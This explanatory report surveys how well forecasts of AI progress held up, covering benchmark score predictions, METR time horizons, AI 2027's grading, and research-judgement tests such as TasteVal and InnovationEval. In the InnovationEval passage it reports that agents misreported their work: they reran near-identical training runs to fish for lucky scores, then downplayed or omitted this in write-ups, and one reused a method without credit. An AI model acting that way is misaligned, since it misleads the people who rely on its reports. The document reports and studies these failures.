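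The forecasts held up across as much as a 1,000-fold increase in the number of queries, for behaviour that included helping with dangerous chemistry and taking power-seeking actions. This success depends on conditions that forecasts of future models lack. The model stays the same, so the forecaster extends the tail of one distribution instead of guessing a new one. The forecaster has many thousands of measurements, compared with the 27 models behind MASK's correlation. The later queries must also resemble the test queries, and they won't if users learn to search for weaknesses.

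A new model has a new set of probabilities. Further training could lower p on every query that Jones and colleagues tested, or raise it on queries where it had been negligible, and the line fitted before that training can't predict either change. The method also has no term for capability, compute or the training recipe. A developer can apply it before release, but only after training the model.

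## How accurate were forecasts of AI research engineering scores?

Forecasters have gone further with the implementation part of AI research than with deception. They have published expected scores and dates, and many of the outcomes are now known. In the most detailed forecast, from February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted the best scores that AI agents would reach in January 2026 on three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software repairs, and Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, has seven open-ended machine learning problems, such as making a program for graphics chips run faster. Its starting code scores 0 and a solution by human experts scores 1, so an agent that improves on the experts' solution scores above 1.

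### Six routes to a benchmark score

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways to predict a model's benchmark score from either its training compute or release date. Two predict the score directly. The other four first predict a capability index, either PC-1 or an Elo rating from the website Chatbot Arena, and use that to predict the score.

All six aim to predict the frontier, not the average model. On the date routes, a model is on the frontier if no earlier model scored higher, and on the compute routes if no model with less compute did. A direct route fits an S-curve to the frontier models,

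score = σ(a · x + b)

where x is the release date or the logarithm of compute. A two-step route uses

index = c · x + d

score = σ(e · index + f)

The researchers fitted the straight line to frontier models only. They fitted the S-curve to all models because they expected general ability and score to be related in the same way for strong and weak models. The S-curve step therefore has much more data than a direct fit.

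Developers often train small models on more text than is efficient, because small models are cheaper to run. Before forecasting, Pimpale and colleagues therefore replaced each model's training compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss.

They backtested the routes on 38 models and six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. The typical errors for frontier models (root mean square, in percentage points) were:

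| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date is a poor predictor of scores across all models, because developers release weak and strong models at the same time, but it is more useful for frontier models. Across all models, predictions from release date had an error of 14.6 points, compared with 6.8 for PC-1 and 8.0 for Elo.

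The ranking of the six routes is tentative because the errors were calculated only on frontier models and some test periods were as short as two months. The backtest used question-and-answer benchmarks, so it could not show how well the method would predict agents' scores a year ahead.

Pimpale and colleagues based their real forecast on release date and Elo, the second-best approach. Compute figures were unavailable for most frontier models, and many lacked the set of benchmark scores needed to calculate PC-1, but almost all had an Elo rating. Elo also has no ceiling, whereas PC-1 stops rising once models have mastered the benchmarks used to calculate it. However, an Elo rating is only meaningful relative to the other models in the pool, so a forecast Elo describes how a future model would compare with the models of early 2025.

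### Forecasts and results for January 2026

The researchers made separate forecasts for light and strong elicitation. For light elicitation, they tested 17 models with simple tools (a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor) and a limit of 50 messages. For strong elicitation, they added the best results from public leaderboards. For RE-Bench, they used METR's scores for eight models. METR had not put much effort into elicitation, so the researchers made a forecast only for light elicitation.

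A group of 421 people had answered similar questions in a survey around the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the results. Most of the respondents who worked in AI were fairly junior, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Forecast, light elicitation | Forecast, strong elicitation | Median survey forecast | Best result by end of 2025 |
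|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The first two results come from Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Opus 4.5. The SWE-bench figure is an average over five trials. On Cybench, Anthropic ran 39 of the 40 tasks, and the missing one could have changed the score by only about two points. The RE-Bench result is Epoch AI's figure for Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks.

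With strong elicitation, the forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The typical error on these two benchmarks was about 12 points, only slightly worse than in the backtest, even though the forecast looked about a year ahead. The forecast also beat an assumption of no progress. Epoch AI lists 35 percent as the best Cybench score at the time of the survey, so that assumption would have been 47 points too low.

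The survey median was slightly less accurate than the formula on both of these benchmarks, and it erred in the same direction as the formula on each. On RE-Bench, the survey median was almost exactly right, while the formula was 0.40 too low. The formula therefore had no clear advantage over asking a few hundred interested people, although the two RE-Bench forecasts assumed different elicitation.

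### Was it the trend, elicitation or reasoning models?

Elicitation made the biggest difference on SWE-bench Verified. The forecast assuming light elicitation was 54 percent, 33 points below the one assuming strong elicitation. That gap is more than five times the strong forecast's error. The light forecasts can't be compared exactly with the results because Anthropic used its own setup, but treating 54 percent as a typical agent's expected score would have badly underestimated the scores developers soon reported.

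Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out reasoning models, which use extra compute to think before they answer. On SWE-bench Verified, the strong forecast was too high instead. Scores did jump with reasoning models, but progress then slowed. The best public result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 62.2 percent, and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model announced in December 2024, had already reached 71.7 percent. That was about half of the rise to Claude Opus 4.5's score of 80.9 percent.

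Reasoning at answering time did not produce the final score either. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9 percent with extended thinking off and 80.6 percent with it on. Reinforcement learning during training may still have helped.

The S-curve fitted to Cybench scores predicted slower progress than occurred. The fit was fragile because, with the simple tools, no model solved more than eight of the 40 tasks and most solved four or fewer. Survey respondents also underestimated progress. Epoch AI suggests that many did not extrapolate the existing trend and that some expected developers to avoid reporting high hacking scores.

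Timing explains part of the Cybench error too. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released about two months before Opus 4.5, scored 60 percent, and the forecast of 66 percent lies between the two models' scores. Frontier scores rise in steps when new models come out, so a single release can change how accurate a forecast for a given date looks.

The RE-Bench error is the hardest to interpret because the forecast and the result measure different things. According to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind left out two tasks that need internet access and ran 24 two-hour attempts at each of the others. It then repeatedly drew 16 of the 24 attempts and, on all but one task, took the best score. Taking the best score can raise a result considerably. If an agent finds a good solution in 10 percent of attempts, a set of 16 attempts will include at least one good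 solution about 81 percent of the time.

METR's older scores may come from a different procedure. Pimpale and colleagues list 0.51 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI gives its score at the end of 2024 as 0.61. Even if the scoring method accounts for the whole difference, adding 0.1 to the forecast only raises it to 0.83, well below 1.13. Faster progress probably explains some of the remaining gap, and the missing tasks may explain some too. Much of the improvement also came from two of the five tasks, on which Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as Google's earlier Gemini 2.5 models. It scored about the same as they did on the other three.

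### Were the intervals too wide to be useful?

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when agents would reach higher scores of 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench and 1 on RE-Bench. They chose 90 percent as an arbitrary sign of strong performance and 1 because it represents expert level.

| Mark | Central forecast | 95 percent interval | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified, strong elicitation | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | 80.9% |
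| 90% on Cybench, strong elicitation | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | 82% |
| Expert level on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | Passed by November 2025 |

With light elicitation, the central forecasts for 90 percent were January 2028 on SWE-bench Verified and June 2027 on Cybench.

On the five RE-Bench tasks that Google DeepMind ran, Gemini 3 Pro passed expert level at least 13 months before the central forecast. This result falls inside the forecast interval, near its early end. The interval spans nearly eight years and would contain most plausible outcomes, so containing this one is only weak evidence that the forecast was good.

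The early end of the interval was more useful than the interval as a whole, and the late end, in 2033, had little practical use. The early end implied a small chance that agents would reach expert level within six months of publication. A developer who prepared for that date would have been ready in time, while one who planned around December 2026 would have been about a year late.

All three intervals extend further after the central date than before it. The researchers took this to mean that they were more uncertain about delays than about early arrivals. But bootstrapping cannot account for new ways of training or testing models. The January 2026 scores on both Cybench and RE-Bench were higher than forecast, so the intervals may not have extended early enough.

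Survey respondents could also give 80 percent intervals, which contained the result 87 percent of the time on both RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, and 70 percent of the time on Cybench. As a group, respondents were reasonably well calibrated on these benchmarks but much less so on AI companies' revenue, where only 58 percent of intervals contained the result.

The forecast was about a benchmark score, and reaching "expert level" on RE-Bench, a score of 1, did not mean that AI could do an expert's job. Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench to detect when a model might automate the work of its own research teams, and it judged Gemini 3 Pro's overall score to be substantially below the alert threshold.

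### Doubts about SWE-bench Verified

The S-curve for SWE-bench Verified assumed that a perfect agent would score 100 percent. Epoch AI estimates that 5 to 10 percent of the problems are faulty. It had also found that the models it had run had together solved 87 percent of all the problems. If faulty tests set the true ceiling at 90 percent, an agent would have to solve every valid problem to reach the mark that Pimpale and colleagues chose. Scaling their forecast of 87 percent to that ceiling gives 78 percent, slightly below the actual result. This correction is rough, because a lower ceiling would also change the fit to the earlier scores. Epoch AI doubts that faulty problems are the reason scores stayed near 80 percent.

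Memorisation would push scores in the other direction. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. A score near 90 percent could reflect better programming or memorised answers. Filtering the training data does not fully solve this. Anthropic removes documents that closely match its tests, but found that reworded questions and answers from a mathematics competition had stayed in Claude Opus 4.5's training data.

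The forecast came within 6 points of the reported score, but given these problems, nobody knows how closely that score tracks the ability to repair unfamiliar software.

### Forecasting the length of tasks

METR's time horizon is meant to avoid the fixed ceiling of a percentage score. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a collection, mostly of software tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which has roughly the form

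chance of success = σ(β · (log h − log t))

where t is the human time for a task and β is the steepness of the curve. At t = h the chance of success is 50 percent, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon.

METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* applied this method to 12 models released since 2019. The horizon had doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Extending that trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, gives a horizon of about two hours for November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Horizons kept growing exponentially, as the trend predicted, but after nine months the actual horizon was 2.4 times the predicted one.

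The post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. At the faster rate, the forecast for November 2025 would have been 4.7 hours, which is almost exactly right, but the author calculated that rate after seeing the results. The author also expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' compute and can no longer grow so quickly.

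### Cotra's forecast and revision

Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third of the 421 people in the 2025 survey, published her forecasts for the year in January 2026. She expected the longest 50 percent time horizon that METR would report by the end of December to be 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she forecast a higher figure because growth might have sped up.

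Cotra withdrew the forecast within weeks. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), she wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

Both of her forecasts are close to what simple extrapolation gives, but the answer depends heavily on the starting point and the growth rate. The table extends each starting value to the end of 2026:

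| Starting point | Doubling every 7 months | Growing ten-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, at 4.8 hours | 17 hours | 53 hours |
| Opus 4.6, at 12 hours | 32 hours | 82 hours |
| Opus 4.6, at the low end of its interval (5.3 hours) | 14 hours | 36 hours |
| Opus 4.6, at the high end of its interval (66 hours) | 178 hours | 450 hours |

The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Compared with Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes, the low end would mean that horizons were doubling every 18 months, and the high end every three weeks. One measurement this uncertain is weak evidence of faster growth. METR's David Rein, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, called the measurement "extremely noisy."

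Cotra knew this and also considered evidence besides the 12-hour figure. Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of METR's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, though it solved only four of them reliably. AI agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler. She no longer found it plausible that, after ten more months of progress, agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks.

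Cotra also gave a reason why horizons might soon grow faster than exponentially. One person usually has to do all of a one-hour task because each step depends on the last, but several people can often divide up a project that takes months. If agents can reliably do two weeks' work and divide up larger projects well, they could make progress on projects of almost any length. She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a project cleanly can itself take months and workers often need to understand the whole, but the possibility makes any upper limit on the forecast hard to defend.

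### A measure that ran out of hard tasks

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take at least eight hours. The new estimates generally fell within the old ones' uncertainty ranges. But within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger collection as nearly saturated. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), the best models could reliably do all but perhaps a dozen of the tasks.

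A horizon estimate becomes unreliable when a model fails too few tasks. Suppose a model solves 90 percent of one-hour tasks and 70 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its estimated horizon, where the fitted curve crosses 50 percent, is about 29 hours. If it solves 75 percent of the eight-hour tasks instead, the estimate rises to 64 hours. With 20 eight-hour tasks, a single extra success would therefore more than double the estimate. Scores near zero cause a similar problem, but here the forecaster extrapolates from the top of the curve.

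Errors in the human completion times add to the problem, since METR had to guess many of the longest ones. These errors flatten the fitted curve, and for a model that passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for them could lower the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent. A 30 percent cut would lower Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 8.

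METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra's original central estimate of 24 hours and her revised one of over 100 hours both exceed that limit. She expected METR to need new tasks even to test the original estimate. Without them, METR could show that models had passed 15 hours, her 20th percentile, but not which central estimate was closer.

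Cotra also gave a 10 percent chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25 percent. She did not derive this estimate from a fitted curve. Other forecasters told her that it seemed high, but after the Opus 4.6 result she again thought it was about right. She considered full automation much more likely within three to five years, because it would also require research judgement and creativity, where AI still seemed weaker than people.

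### How the 2025 predictions of *AI 2027* turned out

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI progress through the end of 2027, when AI that automates its own development leads to superintelligence. It contains enough numbers to be checked year by year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), also by the AI Futures Project, compares the predictions for 2025 with what happened and estimates a pace of progress for each, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

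Overall, measurable progress ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The group averaged by category of prediction to keep computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, from dominating the result. Across the individual predictions, the mean is 75 percent and the median is 84 percent. The group also judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on pace, though it was grading its own work with few constraints.

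One of the clearest forecasting errors was on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. Pimpale and colleagues also expected too much progress on this benchmark, as did the survey respondents, so the error was not specific to people who expect rapid automation. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a staff member who did well overall, coming tenth in the survey, did worst on SWE-bench Verified, where he too predicted too much progress.

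The time-horizon result depends heavily on which version of the forecast is graded. The AI Futures Project compared METR's 80 percent horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five, with two versions of its own prediction. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on its published graph, which contained an error. The comparison with the model's trajectory is a fairer test of the group's reasoning, though readers in April 2025 saw the one on the graph.

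The group used the grades to revise the scenario's dates. At 65 percent of the original pace, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers shifts the period to mid-2028 through mid-2030. Both calculations assume that one year's average pace carries over to later stages of the scenario. Horizons and SWE-bench scores moved at very different speeds that year, so the average is weak evidence of when AI might take over the rest of research.

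## Do engineering trends predict research judgement?

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench give an agent a problem someone else chose and a score to improve. Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Engineering scores could still be a useful early indicator of research judgement if the two improved together.

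Engineering trends may not predict research judgement, because trial and error can replace judgement when trials are quick. Suppose one agent's ideas work 5 percent of the time and another's work 20 percent of the time. If each can quickly test 100 ideas, both will almost certainly find one that works. If each experiment takes a week and they have time for only five, the first agent has a 23 percent chance of success and the second has a 67 percent chance. The two agents would therefore score about the same on a benchmark with fast scoring. Scores on such a benchmark will also rise if agents write and run code faster, even if their ideas are no better.

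Success rates differ a lot even within engineering. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed at 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent of those that involve launching them. Between March and October 2026, success on research tasks that take a person two to four hours doubled from 23 to 46 percent. Analysing a given result is a narrower task than deciding what to measure. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents did better at analysis (58 percent) than at building research infrastructure (43 percent), but still struggled with research judgement and planning experiments.

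### Testing experiment design without the coding

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates experiment design from implementation by dividing the work between two agents. The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words, reads a report of the results and decides what to try next. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs all the code, so a model can't get a better score by being a better programmer.

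TasteVal has eight tasks from AI development, including choosing training data, fine-tuning models and making them resist hostile prompts. The tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published an unused example. In it, the Researcher must select 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, which the Coder then uses to train a small model. The score is the model's average loss, with all languages weighted equally. Only 12 million tokens are in Zulu, so giving each language an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu text between four and five times. The Researcher has to work out whether that is better than using those tokens for other text, and find an experiment that would settle the question.

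Each attempt has 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, and up to 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six attempts per task. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who directed the same Coder under the same limits. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt on each task is the expert baseline.

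The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's hours to reach a score / model's hours to reach the same score

The multiplier is the expert's time divided by the model's time to reach the lower of their two final scores. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. If a weaker model spent all 40 hours on a result that the expert had reached after 10, the multiplier is 0.25. This method works poorly for models far from the expert's level, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5, then converted the results to the expert scale.

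### The trend broke in December 2025

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, about a thirtieth as much as a human attempt. The interval is wide mainly because results varied greatly between tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's score.

The multiplier of frontier models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025. Since the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December, it has doubled every 3.0 months (95 percent interval 1.7 to 5.0).

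A forecaster who extended the old trend, a doubling every 14 months, by nine months would have expected the multiplier to grow by a factor of 2^(9/14), or about 1.6. On the new trend, a doubling every 3 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(9/3) = 8. Starting from GPT-5.2's multiplier of 0.28, the old trend leads to 0.44 and the new one to 2.2, close to the score of Opus 5.5. Growth by a factor of 8 is also outside the old trend's error bars, since even their fast end, a doubling every 6.6 months, gives a factor of only 2.6.

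The forecaster might also have been slow to notice the change. GPT-5.4's multiplier was 0.21, lower than GPT-5.2's. The statistical test for a break needs at least three models on each side, and when Jaffe and Sherburn resampled their data, the break fell on GPT-5.2's release only 48 percent of the time. They found the break in hindsight, and no earlier forecast of it is known.

A correct forecast of general capability would not have been enough to predict the multiplier, because the break also appears when the multiplier is plotted against the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The multiplier doubled every 15.7 index points before GPT-5.2 and every 4.6 points afterwards. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A 14-point rise corresponds to 1.9-fold growth in the multiplier under the old relationship and 8.2-fold growth under the new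 one.

The ECI draws heavily on benchmarks with clear right answers, including programming tests, though it is not purely a measure of engineering. Experiment design improved as the index rose, but the amount of improvement per point changed more than three-fold, so the index is an unreliable basis for forecasting experiment design.

### Slower growth on other measures

The acceleration depends on how one measures progress. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, ignoring how long models took to reach them. A score of 0 matches a deliberately weak starting solution, and a score of 1 matches the expert baseline.

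| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

Final scores doubled every 14.6 months across the whole period (95 percent interval 8.4 to 29.8), with no significant acceleration. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier grew by a factor of 2.7, while the final score rose by only 13 percent.

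Diminishing returns can produce this difference. Late in a project, many hours of experiments may bring only a small improvement, so a slightly better researcher can reach the same result much sooner. Suppose the expert's score after t hours is (t/40)^0.2, and a model's score is always 15 percent higher. The model then matches the expert's 40-hour score after about 20 hours, so a 15 percent higher score corresponds to a compute multiplier of 2.

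The compute multiplier is more useful for estimating how much computing a developer could save on experiments, and the final score is more useful for judging whether AI finds better solutions than people do. The lack of a significant break in final scores is weaker evidence against a change in trend than it may seem, because the most likely break date was again 11 December 2025, and a break that strong would appear by chance about 12 percent of the time.

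Progress looks slower still on another measure. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to use compute to find it. Each error was divided by the typical change between one score and the next. Guessing the previous score gave an average error of 0.61, and random variation alone would give at least 0.21. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures, with the error falling by about 0.05 a year. The fitted curve projects that they will close 90 percent of it by October 2030, with an interval from October 2029 to December 2031. Dated forecasts for a skill that research judgement needs are rare, but this one can't be checked for years.

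### What the tasks leave out

All the tasks come with a fast, reliable score and need only one chip, whereas frontier developers often work at much larger scales and without such a clear signal. To see how much the signal mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. Both multipliers fell by a similar proportion, so there is no sign that progress would be slower on tasks with hidden scoring. The human experts did not attempt this version, and they might have done worse too.

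TasteVal also does not test whether a model can choose a worthwhile problem, and its tasks may not require new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the tested models' solutions, and none contained a major component that was absent from the published literature. Most solutions from the better runs combined existing methods, as did 72 percent of the experts' solutions. Of the experts' other solutions, 20 percent of the total tuned a known recipe and 8 percent modified a component. The experts didn't invent anything by this standard either, so the test can't show whether models are worse at invention.

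*An apple picking model for AI R&D* distinguishes shallow improvements from deeper ones such as Muon, a training method that came out of original research. Muon cut training time by 21 percent in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as fast as possible. If models have advanced mostly by getting better at shallow improvements, progress could slow once those run out.

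Other limitations could make the results too low. Jaffe and Sherburn put little effort into elicitation, and models might do better with budgets closer to those of the human experts. They also point out that developers may not yet be training models specifically to design experiments.

Forecasts of AI progress could change considerably depending on how fast the unmeasured parts of research judgement improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Project's model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that skills they did not measure, such as choosing problems, improve as fast as those they did. Tests on more open-ended research give some reason to doubt that assumption.

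### Rediscovering a human method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test of whether an agent can match a recent human discovery that it has never seen. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Two agents, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. They had no internet access.

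By a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown, the figure was 15 percent. The improvement seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents also misrepresented their results. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up entirely. This problem would have little effect on an engineering score computed by a reliable program, but a research project depends on the researcher reporting such things honestly.

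Generating the idea was only part of the difficulty. The later models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither matched the original result. Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method, without acknowledging its source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. A failed experiment can mean that either the idea or the code is bad, and the researcher has to decide which, so implementation and judgement are hard to separate here.

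The test covers only one discovery, SDPO, which may be unusually hard to match. People published SDPO because it worked, so the comparison also leaves out the human projects that failed.

### Agents on unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced the shadow evaluation. An agent receives the main research question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

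The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. For each, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for using AI models, and a separate computing budget. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents were better at proposing ideas than at pursuing them. They proposed research directions much like those in the original research, and one of their papers scored 3 out of 4 for originality. But they dismissed their hypotheses based on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours.

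The agents asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and those systems raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments. They had time and money to do more. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, they spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their model budgets, and one declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline.

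To check whether the agent software caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex software, and nearly all the same failures occurred. However, two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the team acknowledge another possible bias, which is that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI. The team disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on early conclusions.

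Letting agents choose their own questions does not obviously solve the problem. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI reviewers gave five agent-written papers average scores of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but only 2.6 and 2.0 for generality. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. AI reviewers are a doubtful measure of research quality, but here too the agents seem to have been better at carrying out studies than at choosing informative ones.

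### Do the three results conflict?

Differences between models can't explain the contrast, because some of the same models took more than one of the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol had a final score of 0.92 on TasteVal, where 1 means matching the expert, but it achieved 15 percent of the human gain on InnovationEval. Opus 4.8 matched the experts' final scores on TasteVal, yet both of its papers for Kirgis and colleagues were clear rejections.

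The scores differ partly because the two scales start at different points. TasteVal measures improvement over a deliberately weak solution, while InnovationEval measures improvement over a strong existing method. Suppose a standard recipe gets 90 percent of the way from TasteVal's weak solution to the expert's. A model that scores 0.92 would then have added only a fifth of what the expert added beyond the recipe. The 90 percent figure is hypothetical, since nobody has published where standard recipes fall on TasteVal's scale, but the example shows that scores of 0.92 and 15 percent can be consistent.

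TasteVal's rules also prevent some of the failures that Kirgis and colleagues saw. Its Researchers cannot stop until they have used up their budget, so they cannot finish early with most of the money unspent. They can also track their progress with a running score, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer and when they had found one.

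All three tests found problems with how models decided whether a result was real, even though models did well on TasteVal overall. In the human runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. On InnovationEval, Sol and Fable 5 did repeat their runs, but used the variation to make their results look better. The agents in the shadow evaluations gave too much weight to weak negative results.

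The tests mostly measure different things. TasteVal's fast growth is good evidence about agents' ability to design experiments when the goal and the score are clear, but much weaker evidence about when they will do well on open-ended questions. In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the two models at the top of the ECI did not meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real work tasks, which is another reason for caution about generalizing from test results.

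There is no trend yet for the open-ended tests. Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have, and both teams plan to repeat their tests with newer models. Building a trend will be difficult because a question stops being a fair test once its answer enters the training data, as happened with SDPO. Later models therefore need new questions, which may be easier or harder than the old ones. Each shadow evaluation also takes experts days to grade.

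## Can a capability index show AI speeding up its own development?

Tests of open-ended research are slow and expensive to repeat, so some forecasters look for the effects of research automation instead. If AI speeds up AI research, a capability index should rise faster, and outsiders can check this from benchmark scores alone. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has recently risen by 14 points a year, so at double that pace it would rise by 28 points a year.

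The change would be hard to see at first. After three months at double the pace, the index would be only 3.5 points higher than it would have been, and the 90 percent interval for a leading model's score usually extends about 3 points in each direction. A steeper slope could also come from more training compute or a better training method, with no help from AI.

### How soon would an acceleration show up?

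Ho and colleagues measured the delay with simulated data, where they knew when the acceleration began. The ability of their simulated models rose at a constant rate, then suddenly two, four or eight times as fast, while the difficulty of new benchmarks rose steadily throughout. They gave the detector only the resulting scores, with noise added. It estimated each model's ability, fitted two straight lines to the frontier models, and chose the break date that fitted best. It raised an alarm if the ratio of the second slope to the first exceeded a threshold.

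With moderate noise and every model accelerating, the detector found a twofold acceleration within two to three months. Larger accelerations were hardly any quicker to detect. Noise mattered much more. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27 percent faster when all the models accelerated than when only a quarter did, so an acceleration at a single company might take longer to show.

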